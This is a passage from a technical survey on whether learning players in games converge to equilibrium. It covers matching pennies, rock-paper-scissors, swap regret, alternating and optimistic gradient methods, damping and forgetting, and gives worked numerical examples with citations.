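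The number 8 comes from the case where both players start with the same strategy. We measure how far this strategy is from equilibrium by the difference in log-odds. A small change in log-odds changes a probability by at most a quarter as much, so each round multiplies the difference by a factor between 1 − η(|ε₁| + |ε₂|)/4 and 1. If η is below the limit of 8/(|ε₁| + |ε₂|), this factor stays above −1 and the difference shrinks in size, although the players may jump from one side of the equilibrium to the other. For payoffs between −1 and 1, the limit is at least 2, which is much larger than any step size in the examples so far.

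When the step η is above the limit, identical players can overshoot forever. In the anti-coordination game with payoffs of +1 and −1, the limit is exactly 2. With η = 3, two identical players settle into a cycle, both playing action 1 with probability 0.93 in one round and 0.07 in the next. They choose the same action about 87% of the time, although each wants to differ from the other. The drivers in the earlier routing example alternate between two identical roads in the same way. Piliouras and colleagues prove that with linear delays this cycle attracts play once the step exceeds the same limit.

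The hardest case in the proof is anti-coordination from unequal starts on the same side of the equilibrium. Wang and colleagues handle it by counting how often the players cross the equilibrium probability. Let W be the difference between the players' log-odds. The player with the higher log-odds of action 1 makes that action less attractive to the other, so W grows in every round. Three things can happen in a round:

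- Exactly one player crosses. The players are now on opposite sides, each pushes the other further away, and they separate exponentially fast.
- Both cross. This can happen only when both are within one step of the equilibrium. In that region W grows by at least a fixed percentage each round, but W cannot exceed the width of the region while both players are still inside it. Double crossings must therefore stop.
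- Neither crosses. If this went on forever, both players would creep towards the equilibrium and W would shrink to zero, which is impossible because W only grows.

So eventually exactly one player crosses. The number of double crossings is at most proportional to the logarithm of one over the initial difference in the players' log-odds, which matches the logarithm in the continuous-time escape. With payoffs of +1 and −1, η = 1.5 and an initial difference of one millionth, there are at most 65 double crossings.

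The theorem guarantees convergence from every starting point it covers, but rarely to the mixed equilibrium. In anti-coordination games, the players reach it only if they start alike. Wang and colleagues give the example of two identical banks, each of which offers either cheap loans to customers with good credit or expensive loans to a wider group. When the payoffs make this an anti-coordination game, a slight initial difference leads the banks to offer different types of loan. The proofs also require both players to use the same step size, and they give no convergence rate for the slower cases. Wang and colleagues list both gaps as open problems in their summary, along with games with more than two actions.

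### How identical players become different

If two identical players want to coordinate on different actions, no deterministic rule can help them, because whatever one does, the other does too. Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller studied a problem of this kind in their 1990 work on repeated coordination games. Their players have the same interests but no common language for telling the actions or each other apart. They have to randomise until chance produces a useful outcome, which they can then use as a precedent.

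In the taxi game, the two taxis can each toss a fair coin every round until they choose differently, and then stick to those choices. They succeed with probability ½ in each round, so they need two rounds on average, and the chance that they have still not chosen differently after ten rounds is less than one in a thousand. Both taxis follow the same rule throughout, but they end up behaving differently because the rule depends on their histories, which the coin tosses make different.

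The learning rules in this section lack this escape because the players respond to each other's exact probabilities. Players who see only actions have to estimate those probabilities. *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (Galla, 2011) models two players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma who each observe N moves before they update. The resulting error is proportional to 1/√N, and in the simulations it kept play cycling where learning from exact probabilities would have settled.

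The same kind of error soon separates players who start alike. Suppose two players begin the anti-coordination game at the centre, use η = 0.1 and observe 10,000 of each other's moves before each update. Their estimates are typically off by about 0.005, so after one update their strategies differ by roughly 0.0007. At the growth rate found above, they separate almost completely after about a hundred updates. A hundred times as many observations would delay this by only about 24 updates.

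Identical strategies aren't always this fragile. Emmons and colleagues describe ten robots that each choose between three actions. All receive 1 if everyone plays the first action, slightly more than 1 if exactly one robot plays the second and the rest play the third, and nothing otherwise. The best strategy that all ten can share is to play the first action. If they each mixed between the other two, exactly one robot would play the second too rarely for the slightly higher payoff to make up for the failures. Playing the first action is stable even against small deviations that differ between robots. For a broad class of games with a common payoff, they prove that a locally best shared strategy is unstable against such deviations exactly when at least one player is mixing.

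### Learners without swap regret

In zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, players who start alike do not converge under exponential weights, but they can if they use a no-swap-regret rule, which is more demanding. Such a rule guarantees that a player's swap regret per round goes to zero, whatever the opponent does. Unlike ordinary regret, swap regret compares the player's earnings with those of the best replacement rule, such as "play paper every time you played rock, and keep your other moves the same".

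Paes Leme, Piliouras and Schneider (2024), in *Convergence of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in Self-Play*, prove that in almost all exchange-symmetric zero-sum games, if two players start alike and use the same no-swap-regret rule, they are close to the equilibrium in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The result holds for every no-swap-regret rule.

Their simulations of rock-paper-scissors show what swap regret detects. Under exponential weights, each player's average strategy was ⅓ on every action, so ordinary regret revealed no problem. But the players tended to favor the same action at the same time, and each matching pair of actions had an average probability of 0.120 instead of 0.111. A player who replaced rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock would have gained about 0.045 per round. Under a no-swap-regret algorithm by Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour, all nine pairs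 had a probability of 0.111.

The proof generalises this observation. No-swap-regret play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, which are patterns of joint play in which neither player can gain by using a rule that replaces some actions with others. In almost all exchange-symmetric zero-sum games, the only such pattern is the Nash equilibrium, in which the players choose independently. A second one would require a certain determinant of payoffs to be exactly zero, and almost any small change to the payoffs makes it nonzero. If two identical players each play rock with probability r in some round, the probability that both play it is r². For their joint play, averaged over rounds, to approach independence, the average of r² must approach the square of the average of r. The difference is the variance of r, so the variance must go to zero, and r can be far from its average only in a vanishing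 share of rounds.

Paes Leme and colleagues show that each of the three conditions is necessary.

| Condition dropped | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal start | Blum and Mansour's algorithm in rock-paper-scissors, unequal starts | no convergence to the equilibrium in simulation |
| Exchange-symmetric game | matching pennies | the players keep circling or spiral outwards |
| No swap regret, only low ordinary regret | exponential weights in rock-paper-scissors, equal start | the average converges, the current strategies do not |

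Players can fail to converge in matching pennies even though swap regret is easy to control there. With two actions, the only replacement rules that change anything are "always heads", "always tails" and "switch". The gain from switching is the sum of the other two gains, so swap regret is at most twice ordinary regret. The replicator dynamics keep ordinary regret bounded, and therefore swap regret too, but the players still circle the equilibrium forever.

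The theorem shows that play is near the equilibrium in all but a vanishing share of rounds, and no stronger result is possible. A player could insert arbitrary moves into any no-swap-regret rule at longer and longer intervals without losing the no-swap-regret property, so the theorem cannot guarantee that play eventually stays near the equilibrium.

Paes Leme and colleagues prove that a rule must also take the order of events into account to have low swap regret in every game. Exponential weights and fictitious play ignore order because they use only total scores. Suppose that a player earns 1 for matching the opponent's choice among three actions. The opponent plays action 1 for a third of the rounds, then action 2 for slightly more than a third, then action 3 for the rest. A player who follows the highest total score plays action 1 for about two thirds of the game and then action 2 until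 the end. If the player had played action 3 every time they played action 2, they would have matched the opponent in nearly all of the last third.

With more players, even an equal start and low swap regret together do not guarantee that the current strategies converge. Piliouras and colleagues construct a game for six players with two actions each. The players form two groups of three, and each player has a counterpart in the other group. If counterparts start alike, they stay alike under the replicator dynamics. Swap regret then stays bounded and the time averages converge to an equilibrium, but the current strategies are chaotic.

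Piliouras and colleagues then simulated ten runs in which counterparts differed by about 0.00001 at the start. The players followed the chaotic path for a while, but the difference grew exponentially and the counterparts separated. Four of the six players eventually settled on a single action, while the other two cycled. Which two kept cycling depended on the exact initial differences.

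## Does convergence return if the players or their payoffs are made unequal?

In an anti-coordination game, two players who start alike converge to the central equilibrium, but a tiny difference between their starting points prevents this. In matching pennies, equal players do not converge, so making them unequal might produce convergence. They could differ in their stakes, how fast they learn, who moves first, how freely they leave the centre, or how much they remember.

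All of these differences can be tried on the equations that describe the replicator dynamics near the centre of matching pennies:

u′ = v

v′ = −u

As before, u is the matcher's deviation from ½, v is the mismatcher's, and each lap takes 6.28 units of time. Gradient play follows the same equations four times as fast.

### Unequal payoffs

Take the earlier version of matching pennies with unequal stakes, which move the centre to x = ⅓ and y = ⅔. The replicator equations become

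x′ = x(1 − x)(6y − 4)

y′ = y(1 − y)(1 − 3x)

The matcher's stakes determine the mismatcher's equilibrium probability, and the other way round, because each player's mix has to make the opponent indifferent.

The players still circle this new centre, because the product

x(1 − x)²y⁴(1 − y)²

never changes. As in the ordinary game, the two players' parts of its logarithm change at opposite rates.

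The same calculation works for every two-action game with cyclic best replies, whether or not it is zero-sum. Suppose that the matcher's advantage from heads is a(y − q) and the mismatcher's is −b(x − p), where a and b are positive. The conserved quantity is then

b[p ln x + (1 − p) ln(1 − x)] + a[q ln y + (1 − q) ln(1 − y)]

The conserved quantity has a single peak at (p, q) and falls without limit towards the edges, so every orbit is a closed curve around (p, q). Changing the stakes moves the centre and reshapes the orbits, but cannot make them spiral inwards. The time averages converge to the new centre, for the same reason as in the ordinary game.

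Players who learn in steps also fail to converge when the stakes are unequal. Under simultaneous gradient play, each step multiplies bu² + av² by 1 + abη², with u and v measured from the new centre. In the example ab is 18, compared with 16 in ordinary matching pennies, so the players spiral outwards slightly faster.

### Unequal speeds

If the mismatcher learns τ times as fast as the matcher, the second equation becomes v′ = −τu. The quantity τu² + v² is then constant, so the orbit is an ellipse, with frequency √τ. With τ = 4, each cycle takes half as long as it does when the players learn equally fast, and the mismatcher swings twice as far from ½ as the matcher does.

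Making one player learn τ times as fast has the same effect as multiplying all of that player's payoffs by τ, so unequal learning rates are a special case of unequal payoffs in which the centre stays where it was. A lemma in *Multiagent Learning in the Presence of Agents with Limitations* (Bowling, 2003) covers both cases. It shows that gradient play with infinitesimal steps follows an ellipse around the centre as long as the two learning rates stay constant.

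A very large difference in speed brings the slower player close to equilibrium. Under gradient play that stops at the edges of the square, if one player learns τ times as fast as the other, the slower player always ends up within 1/(2√τ) of ½, which is 0.05 when τ is 100. But the faster player may still move from 0 to 1 and back in every cycle.

### Taking turns

Now let the matcher move first and the mismatcher respond to the matcher's new strategy, instead of both responding to the old position. With h for the step size in the simplified system (4η in matching pennies), one round is

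u(t+1) = u(t) + hv(t)

v(t+1) = v(t) − hu(t+1) = −hu(t) + (1 − h²)v(t)

This update multiplies areas by its determinant, (1 − h²) + h² = 1, so it preserves them. For simultaneous updates the determinant is 1 + h², so areas grow. The update also leaves u² + v² + huv unchanged, so for h below 2 the pair (u, v) stays on an ellipse.

In the earlier example with η = 0.05, players who started at x = 0.6 and y = 0.5 and updated simultaneously reached the edge of the square after about 82 rounds. If they take turns instead, their distance from the centre stays between 0.095 and 0.105 forever.

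In *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras study zero-sum games of any size with unbounded strategies, where the players take turns updating and may use different step sizes η₁ and η₂. They prove that if √(η₁η₂) is below 2 divided by the largest singular value of the payoff matrix, play stays bounded and, from almost every start, keeps returning arbitrarily close to where it began. Play also stays at least a fixed distance from the equilibrium, so taking turns replaces the outward spiral of simultaneous updates with a cycle but does not produce convergence.

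Taking turns also keeps a player's regret bounded, whatever the opponent does. Each player faces every opposing strategy twice, once before its own update and once after. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras show that the total payoff from these two meetings equals the change in the squared length of the player's strategy vector, divided by its step size. When these changes are summed, only the terms for the first and last strategies remain, so regret against any fixed strategy is at most that strategy's squared distance from the starting strategy, divided by the step size. This guarantee is partly due to an advantage that simultaneous play does not offer, since the player receives half of its payoffs after responding to the opponent's current strategy.

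Probabilities are bounded, which complicates the argument because the conserved quantity can change when play hits the boundary. In *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) show that in zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium, hitting the boundary can only lower an energy made up of the players' squared distances from equilibrium and a small payoff term. In their run of rock-paper-scissors, play first hits the boundary repeatedly and loses energy each time. It then settles into a cycle that no longer touches the boundary, and the energy stays constant.

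The total energy that play can lose is limited, and so is the total error that the edges add to the players' regret. The duality gap of the time averages after T rounds is therefore at most

(9 + 4ηL)/(ηT)

where L is the largest singular value of the payoff matrix. The step size η must be no larger than the smallest equilibrium probability divided by L. In rock-paper-scissors L is √3, so η can be up to about 0.19, which gives a bound of about 54/T. The guarantee for simultaneous gradient play is only of order 1/√T.

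Nan and colleagues also compared taking turns with simultaneous play in random games with up to 60 actions for one player and 120 for the other. With a step size of 0.01 and a million rounds, the averages of players who took turns approached equilibrium at a rate of about 1/T, while those of simultaneous players did not converge. Some of these games have no fully mixed equilibrium, and for those the proof covers only starting points near an equilibrium. The gain from taking turns also depends on the learning rule. For fictitious play with turns, Nan and colleagues cite a lower bound of order 1/√T.

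With some other rules, whether the current strategies converge depends on the order of moves. In regret matching, a player chooses each action with a probability proportional to how much more that action would have earned than the player did, ignoring actions that would have earned less. Superhuman poker programs have used rules of this family with turn-taking. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) studies a variant that counts the latest round's differences one and a half times when choosing the next strategy, on the assumption that the opponent will play similarly again. The paper constructs a zero-sum game in which this rule converges to a single equilibrium if the players take turns. If they move simultaneously from the same start, the duality gap of their current strategies stays above a fixed positive level.

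### Damping one player

Suppose that the matcher pays a small cost for moving away from ½, which pulls it back at a rate μ:

u′ = v − μu

v′ = −u

The squared distance from the centre now changes at the rate 2uv − 2μu² − 2uv = −2μu², so it falls except when the matcher is passing through ½. The damping acts directly only on the matcher, but it also reduces the mismatcher's deviation, because a quarter of a lap later that deviation has become the matcher's.

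The eigenvalues solve λ² + μλ + 1 = 0, and for μ below 2 their real part is −μ/2. With μ = 0.2, the distance from the centre shrinks like e^(−0.1t), so it halves in about 7 units of time, or 1.1 laps. Stronger damping speeds up convergence only until μ reaches 2. Above 2, the matcher hardly responds to the mismatcher, and with μ = 10 the pair approaches the centre about as slowly as with μ = 0.2.

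The inward pull can also overcome the outward drift caused by simultaneous steps. When μ is below 2, one step of size h multiplies the size of each eigenvector component by √(1 − hμ + h²), so the players converge if h is smaller than μ.

To choose a cost centred on ½, the matcher would have to know its equilibrium strategy already. If the cost pulls it towards ½ + c instead, the first equation becomes u′ = v − μ(u − c), and the point of rest is

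u = 0, v = −μc

The matcher still ends exactly at ½, although its cost pulls it elsewhere. The mismatcher, an ordinary learner, stops moving only when heads and tails are equally good for it, which requires x = ½. The mismatcher must then be far enough from ½ that the matcher's incentive to play heads or tails cancels the pull. With μ = 0.2 and c = 0.3, the players end at x = 0.5 and y = 0.44. The matcher fails to end at ½ only if the cancelling position would lie outside the square. If both players' payoffs include such costs, in general neither ends exactly at equilibrium.

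*Asymmetric Perturbation in Solving Bilinear Saddle-Point Optimization* (Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version for zero-sum games. The method subtracts ½μ times the sum of one player's squared probabilities from that player's payoff, a penalty that favours equal probabilities. One example is rock-paper-scissors with one of the three stakes tripled, which has equilibrium probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. With μ = 1.5 and small alternating gradient steps, the penalised player converged to these probabilities. The players converged to a point far from equilibrium when both were penalised, and cycled when neither was.

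Solving for the point of rest in this game shows where the undamped player goes. Its probabilities are

0.2 + 0.08μ, 0.6 and 0.2 − 0.08μ

so for μ = 1.5 they are 0.32, 0.6 and 0.08. The last one reaches zero at μ = 2.5, which is also the limit that Abe and colleagues report for this game. With stronger damping, the undamped player has no room left to offset the cost, and the damped player leaves its equilibrium strategy.

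Abe and colleagues explain the result through the damped player's worst-case loss. In matching pennies, a matcher who plays heads with probability x loses |2x − 1| against a best reply. The graph of this loss is a V with its lowest point at ½, and adding a cost with a gentle enough slope does not move that point. In every zero-sum game, the worst-case loss rises at least in proportion to the distance from the player's equilibrium strategies, so a small enough μ always keeps the minimum at an equilibrium strategy. The damped player then approaches equilibrium exponentially fast.

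This method has two drawbacks. The guarantee covers only the damped player, so finding both equilibrium strategies takes two runs, each damping a different player. The largest μ that works also depends on the game and can be arbitrarily small. Abe and colleagues therefore halve μ until the result is accurate enough. For any given game, the number of halvings needed has a limit that doesn't depend on the accuracy required.

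With more than two actions, a player can be damped in some directions and not in others. Wang and Chizat (2023), in *Local Convergence of Gradient Methods for Min-Max Games*, work out when this partial damping is enough for convergence from nearby starts in two-player zero-sum games with smooth payoffs. Without damping, play near the equilibrium combines separate rotations, each linking one direction in the first player's strategies with one in the second player's. Partial damping produces convergence if and only if it acts on every possible rotation. If the payoffs that link the players are drawn at random, damping a single direction is enough with probability 1.

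Standard rock-paper-scissors is an exception. Suppose that player 1 is penalized only when its probability of rock differs from ⅓. Player 1 can then shift probability between paper and scissors, while player 2 shifts it between rock and the other two moves equally. Each player's shifts drive the other's, and player 1's probability of rock stays at ⅓, so the penalty never applies and the players circle forever. The penalty that Abe and colleagues use avoids this because it damps one player's movement in every direction.

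Wang and Chizat also find that, under weak damping, each rotation shrinks at a rate equal to the average damping on its two directions. In the system above, the damping is μ on one direction and 0 on the other, so the rate is again μ/2. In large games with randomly oriented rotations and well-spread damping, the speed of convergence depends on the average damping over all directions, whereas in ordinary minimisation it depends on the least curved direction.

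### Learning slowly when winning and fast when losing

A constant difference in learning speed does not restore convergence because its effects cancel. If the mismatcher always learns faster, the orbit shrinks during one quarter of a lap and stretches back during the next. In 2002, Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso proposed "win or learn fast", a rule that avoids this cancellation by varying each player's speed. A player learns at a low rate ℓmin while winning and at a high rate ℓmax while losing. It is winning if its current strategy earns more against the opponent's current strategy than its equilibrium strategy would.

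In matching pennies, the matcher's current strategy earns 4uv more than its equilibrium strategy would, so the matcher is winning when u and v have the same sign, and the mismatcher is winning when they have opposite signs. The matcher's velocity has the sign of v, so when the matcher is winning it is also moving away from ½. Bowling proves that in every two-action game with cyclic best replies, a player is winning exactly when it is moving away from the centre. Players who follow the rule therefore move away from the centre slowly and return quickly.

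Within each quadrant both learning rates are constant, so play follows part of an ellipse. For example, while the matcher is winning, u′ = ℓmin·v and v′ = −ℓmax·u. The pair enters this quadrant with the matcher at ½ and the mismatcher a distance v₀ from ½. It leaves with the mismatcher at ½ and the matcher a distance v₀√(ℓmin/ℓmax) from ½. In the next quadrant the players swap roles, and the distance shrinks by the same factor. The table shows one lap from x = 0.5 and y = 0.9 when the high rate is twice the low one.

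| Quadrant | Matcher | Mismatcher | Position at the end | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x > ½, y > ½ | winning, slow | losing, fast | (0.783, 0.5) | 0.283 |
| x > ½, y < ½ | losing, fast | winning, slow | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.2 |
| x < ½, y < ½ | winning, slow | losing, fast | (0.359, 0.5) | 0.141 |
| x < ½, y > ½ | losing, fast | winning, slow | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.1 |

Each lap multiplies the distance by (ℓmin/ℓmax)², here ¼. If the players start so far out that they hit an edge, they slide along it and eventually enter the region where this argument applies. In the other two-action games, gradient play reaches an equilibrium at any positive speeds. Bowling therefore concludes that two players who follow the rule with infinitesimal steps converge to a Nash equilibrium in every two-action game.

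Play converges even if only one player uses the rule. If the matcher uses it and the mismatcher learns at a constant rate, each lap multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by ℓmin/ℓmax, so the distance halves each lap with the rates in the table.

The definition of winning matters outside zero-sum games. A player might instead compare its current payoff with its payoff at equilibrium. If the matcher also takes a fixed loss whenever the mismatcher plays heads, the loss does not affect which action is better for the matcher. But when the mismatcher plays heads often, the loss can push the matcher's payoff below the equilibrium level while the matcher is moving away from ½. Under the alternative definition, the matcher would then count as losing and would move away fast. Bowling notes that the two definitions agree in zero-sum games with mixed equilibria.

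To apply the rule exactly, a player needs to know its own equilibrium strategy, which it could simply play if its only aim were to be at equilibrium. Conitzer and Sandholm point out in *AWESOME* that the convergence proof also assumes players can observe each other's mixed strategies. Bowling and Veloso's practical version avoids both requirements. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes, the player learns only from its own rewards and keeps a running average of its past strategies. It compares its current strategy with this average instead of the equilibrium strategy. The substitute makes sense in zero-sum games, where averages often approach equilibrium even when current play does not.

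The evidence for the practical version comes from simulations. According to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), it converged to equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors, but the same learner without the variable rate did not. A later rule, weighted policy learning, varies its rate continuously instead of switching between two values. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) notes that weighted policy learning needs considerably less information than the original rule.

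### Giving one player a longer memory

So far, the previous round has affected a player's choice only through slow learning. In *Memory Asymmetry Creates Heteroclinic Orbits to Nash Equilibrium*, Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe (2023) let one player react to the previous round directly. In matching pennies, this player has four probabilities of heads, one for each possible outcome of the last round, while the opponent has a single probability y. Both follow a version of the replicator dynamics and learn so slowly that only their long-run average payoffs matter.

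Suppose that the matcher has the memory, and plays heads with probability 0.8 after the mismatcher showed heads and 0.2 after it showed tails. In the long run the matcher then plays heads 0.2 + 0.6y of the time, so its overall frequency of heads follows the mismatcher's probability. The mismatcher's average payoff is

−0.6(2y − 1)²

If the matcher had no memory, this payoff would be a straight line in y. Because the matcher remembers and exploits any bias, the payoff is instead a curve that peaks at exactly y = ½. The matcher's reactions therefore damp the mismatcher's swings without an artificial penalty on either player.

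If the matcher instead played heads with probability 0.2 after heads and 0.8 after tails, the mismatcher's payoff would be +0.6(2y − 1)², and the mismatcher would gain by moving away from ½ in either direction. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that play can rest wherever y is ½ and the matcher's overall frequency of heads is ½, which many combinations of the four probabilities achieve. Roughly half of these resting points are stable, those where the matcher's frequency of heads would rise with y. Play moves away from the others. In their example, play leaves an unstable point, the matcher learns to copy the mismatcher's last move more often, and the pair settles at a stable point, where the matcher's ability to exploit a bias earns it nothing because the mismatcher no longer has one.

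The proof covers two-action zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium, in which one player remembers one round and the other remembers none. It establishes convergence only from starts close to a stable point. Fujimoto and colleagues found wider convergence in simulations from random starts, including in rock-paper-scissors, a four-action version of it, and games in which one player remembered two rounds and the other remembered one. In all these cases, one player remembered more than the other, but when both remembered equally far back, play moved away from the equilibrium.

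| Difference between the players | Current strategies | Time averages | Where the result applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal payoffs | cycle around a new centre | converge to the new centre | two-action games with cyclic best replies, continuous time |
| Unequal constant speeds | cycle on a stretched orbit | converge to equilibrium | two-action games with cyclic best replies, continuous time |
| Taking turns under gradient play | stay in a bounded cycle | converge to equilibrium at rate 1/T | zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium, small steps |
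| One player damped towards its equilibrium strategy | converge to equilibrium | converge to equilibrium | near a fully mixed equilibrium of a zero-sum game, if the damping acts on every rotation |
| One player damped towards another point | damped player reaches its equilibrium strategy; the other ends off its own | same as current strategies | zero-sum games, weak enough damping |
| Win or learn fast, used by one player or both | converge to equilibrium | converge to equilibrium | two-action games, infinitesimal steps |
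| One player with a longer memory | converge to equilibrium | converge to equilibrium | proved near stable points for memories of one round and none; wider convergence in simulations |

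## Which learning rules do settle at the equilibrium, and can any rule always do so?

In matching pennies, damping one player is enough to make both players settle. The cycling also stops if both players anticipate the opponent's next move, or if both let old payoffs fade. Neither of these two changes works in every game, and several theorems show that large classes of rules cannot work in every game.

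### Looking one step ahead

In the earlier game where one player picks x to minimise xy and the other picks y to maximise it, simultaneous gradient steps multiply the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + η². The extragradient method adds a trial step, in which the players work out where an ordinary step would take them:

x̂ = x(t) − ηy(t)

ŷ = y(t) + ηx(t)

They then return to where they were and take the real step, using the payoffs at the trial point:

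x(t+1) = x(t) − ηŷ = (1 − η²)x(t) − ηy(t)

y(t+1) = y(t) + ηx̂ = (1 − η²)y(t) + ηx(t)

If we square both lines and add them, the terms in xy cancel, and the squared distance is multiplied by

(1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴

This is less than 1 for every η between 0 and 1. At η = 0.2 it is 0.9616, so the distance halves in about 35 steps, whereas simultaneous steps of the same size double it in about as many. This step size corresponds to η = 0.05 in matching pennies.

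The new term, −η²x(t), pulls x towards zero. It comes from the opponent's reaction, since a positive x makes y rise, and a higher y gives the first player a reason to lower x. Under plain gradient play this correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late, but the trial step makes it arrive sooner. The look-ahead therefore damps both players' oscillations, and neither player needs to know in advance where the equilibrium is.

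Ideally, each player would respond to the opponent's next strategy instead of a guess at it. This "implicit" step would multiply the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1/(1 + η²), which equals 1 − η² + η⁴ − η⁶ and so on. The extragradient step multiplies it by the first three terms, 1 − η² + η⁴.

### Reusing the last payoff

An extragradient player has to evaluate its payoffs twice per step, and the opponent has to reveal a trial strategy that it does not play. The optimistic gradient method avoids both by using the previous round to forecast the next:

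x(t+1) = x(t) − η[2y(t) − y(t−1)]

y(t+1) = y(t) + η[2x(t) − x(t−1)]

The first bracket equals y(t) plus the latest change in y, so the player assumes that its opponent will change its strategy by the same amount again. For η up to ½, each step eventually multiplies the squared distance by ½(1 + √(1 − 4η²)). At η = 0.2 this factor is 0.958, and the distance halves in about 33 steps, slightly faster than with the extragradient method and with half as many evaluations. But the optimistic method stops converging when η reaches about 0.58, compared with 1 for extragradient. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues, 2026) traces the extragradient method to Korpelevich in 1976 and the optimistic one to Popov in 1980.

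Optimistic exponential weights applies the same forecast to scores. A player multiplies each action's probability by

exp(η × [2 × this round's payoff − last round's payoff])

and rescales. The rule converges in zero-sum games, although it can pass through very slow stages on the way. Cheung and Piliouras show that it shrinks volumes in score space in these games, where ordinary exponential weights expands them. In coordination games, where both players receive the same payoff, the roles are reversed. At the centre of the two-action coordination game with payoffs of +1 and −1, for example, the optimistic version multiplies small areas by about 1 + η² each round. Cheung and Piliouras therefore describe optimism as having no free lunch.

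### Forgetting and regularisation as friction

Now suppose that both players' scores lose a fraction α of their value in every round. The matcher's log-odds on heads then follow

D(t+1) = (1 − α)D(t) + η(4y(t) − 2)

Entropy regularisation leads to the same equation. Each player receives a bonus of τ times the entropy of its own mixed strategy, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. Exponential weights then pulls the log-odds back by ητD(t) in each round, so α = ητ. With small steps near the centre of matching pennies, the equations become

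u′ = v − τu

v′ = −u − τv

and the distance shrinks like e^(−τt), twice as fast as when only one player has damping of the same strength.

Matching pennies is a favourable case, because this friction pulls towards equal probabilities and the equilibrium happens to be there. In the earlier version with unequal stakes, the equilibrium is x = ⅓ and y = ⅔, and the players come to rest where each one's incentive to move balances the pull:

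6y − 4 = τ ln[x/(1 − x)]

1 − 3x = τ ln[y/(1 − y)]

| Strength of the pull, τ | Where the players come to rest (x, y) | Time to halve the distance from that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | they circle (0.333, 0.667) | never |
| 0.01 | (0.331, 0.665) | 69 |
| 0.1 | (0.312, 0.654) | 6.9 |
| 1 | (0.300, 0.525) | 0.69 |

A stronger pull brings the players to rest sooner but further from the equilibrium.

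One remedy is to weaken the pull over time, but this also reduces the damping as the players approach the equilibrium. The pull must weaken slowly enough for the players to keep up with the rest point as it moves.

The other remedy is to keep the strength and move the target. The players start with a pull towards some reference pair of strategies, wait until they come to rest, and use the resting point as the next reference. In the game with payoff xy, a quadratic penalty of strength τ around the reference (x₀, y₀) brings them to rest at

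x = x₀ − y/τ

y = y₀ + x/τ

This is an implicit step with η = 1/τ. Each change of target therefore multiplies the squared distance by τ²/(1 + τ²), which is ½ for τ = 1 and 1/101 for τ = 0.1. With a weaker pull, the players need fewer changes of target but take longer to settle after each one.

### How much forgetting is enough

Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, worked out when forgetting makes play settle in two-action games. They used experience-weighted attraction, a model that Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho fitted to laboratory data. In its basic deterministic form, where players observe many moves between updates, the model reduces to exponential weights with forgetting.

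In matching pennies with payoffs of +1 and −1, each round multiplies a small distance from the centre by √((1 − α)² + η²). The centre is therefore stable if

η ≤ √(2α − α²)

To settle at the equilibrium, the players need to forget about 0.5% of their scores per round when η = 0.1, 13% when η = 0.5, and everything except the latest round when η = 1. When η is above 1, no amount of forgetting is enough, because the players overreact even to a single round.

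Pangallo and colleagues extend the analysis to all two-action games. Whether play settles depends on how much the players forget relative to how strongly they respond to payoffs.

| Kind of game | Little forgetting | Heavy forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| One player or both have a clearly better action | rest near the pure equilibrium | rest near equal probabilities |
| Coordination or anti-coordination | rest near one of the pure equilibria | rest near equal probabilities |
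| Cyclic best replies, as in matching pennies | cycles or chaos | rest near equal probabilities |

Heavy forgetting thus stops the cycling by making players less responsive to payoffs in every game, even where responding would help them. In the anti-coordination game with payoffs of +1 and −1, if α is at least η, both players end up choosing between the two actions with equal probability, even if they start differently. They then choose the same action half the time, although they could have avoided doing so altogether. With η = 0.1, forgetting between 0.5% and 10% per round makes play settle in matching pennies while still letting players come to favor different actions in the anti-coordination game.

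When forgetting is too weak, play can be chaotic as well as cyclic. Pangallo and colleagues studied a game in which one player pays the other 11.8 if both choose the first action, 1.8 if both choose the second, and nothing otherwise. With η = 1, they found that ranges of forgetting rates that produced chaos alternated with ranges that produced regular cycles. Continuous-time learning with two actions cannot be chaotic, so the chaos is another effect of discrete steps.

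### Friction that does not stop the cycling

In the games so far, a player adjusts the probabilities of a fixed list of actions. Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien, in *Oscillating solutions to the mean-field Langevin descent-ascent flow*, study players whose actions are points on a line. One player minimises and the other maximises

kxy − x²/2 + x⁴/12 + y²/2 − y⁴/12

where k measures how strongly the players affect each other. Under continuous gradient play,

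x′ = −ky + x − x³/3

y′ = kx + y − y³/3

The terms in k rotate the pair around the origin, as in matching pennies. The other terms push each player away from zero when it is close and back toward zero when it is far. The squared distance from the origin therefore ends up between 3 and 6, and for k of at least 1, play from every start except the origin approaches a single closed cycle. As k grows, this cycle approaches a circle of radius 2, and play goes around it once in about 2π/k units of time.

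A mixed strategy in this game is a cloud of points, each of which follows the gradient of its average payoff against the other player's cloud. Entropy regularisation adds random noise that spreads the clouds out. The regularised game has exactly one equilibrium, and play can converge only there. Whether play always converges was an open question until Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien proved that it does not. If k is large enough, the noise is weak enough, and both players start at a point on the cycle, the centres of the two clouds go round the origin forever.

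The average payoff is still linear in each of the two probability distributions, as in a finite zero-sum game. But exponential weights can raise the probability of a distant action directly, whereas here the points have to travel there, and the slope of the payoff along the way may push them in the wrong direction. Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien cite proofs of global convergence for modified versions in which the two players adjust on very different timescales.

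### What is known for finite zero-sum games

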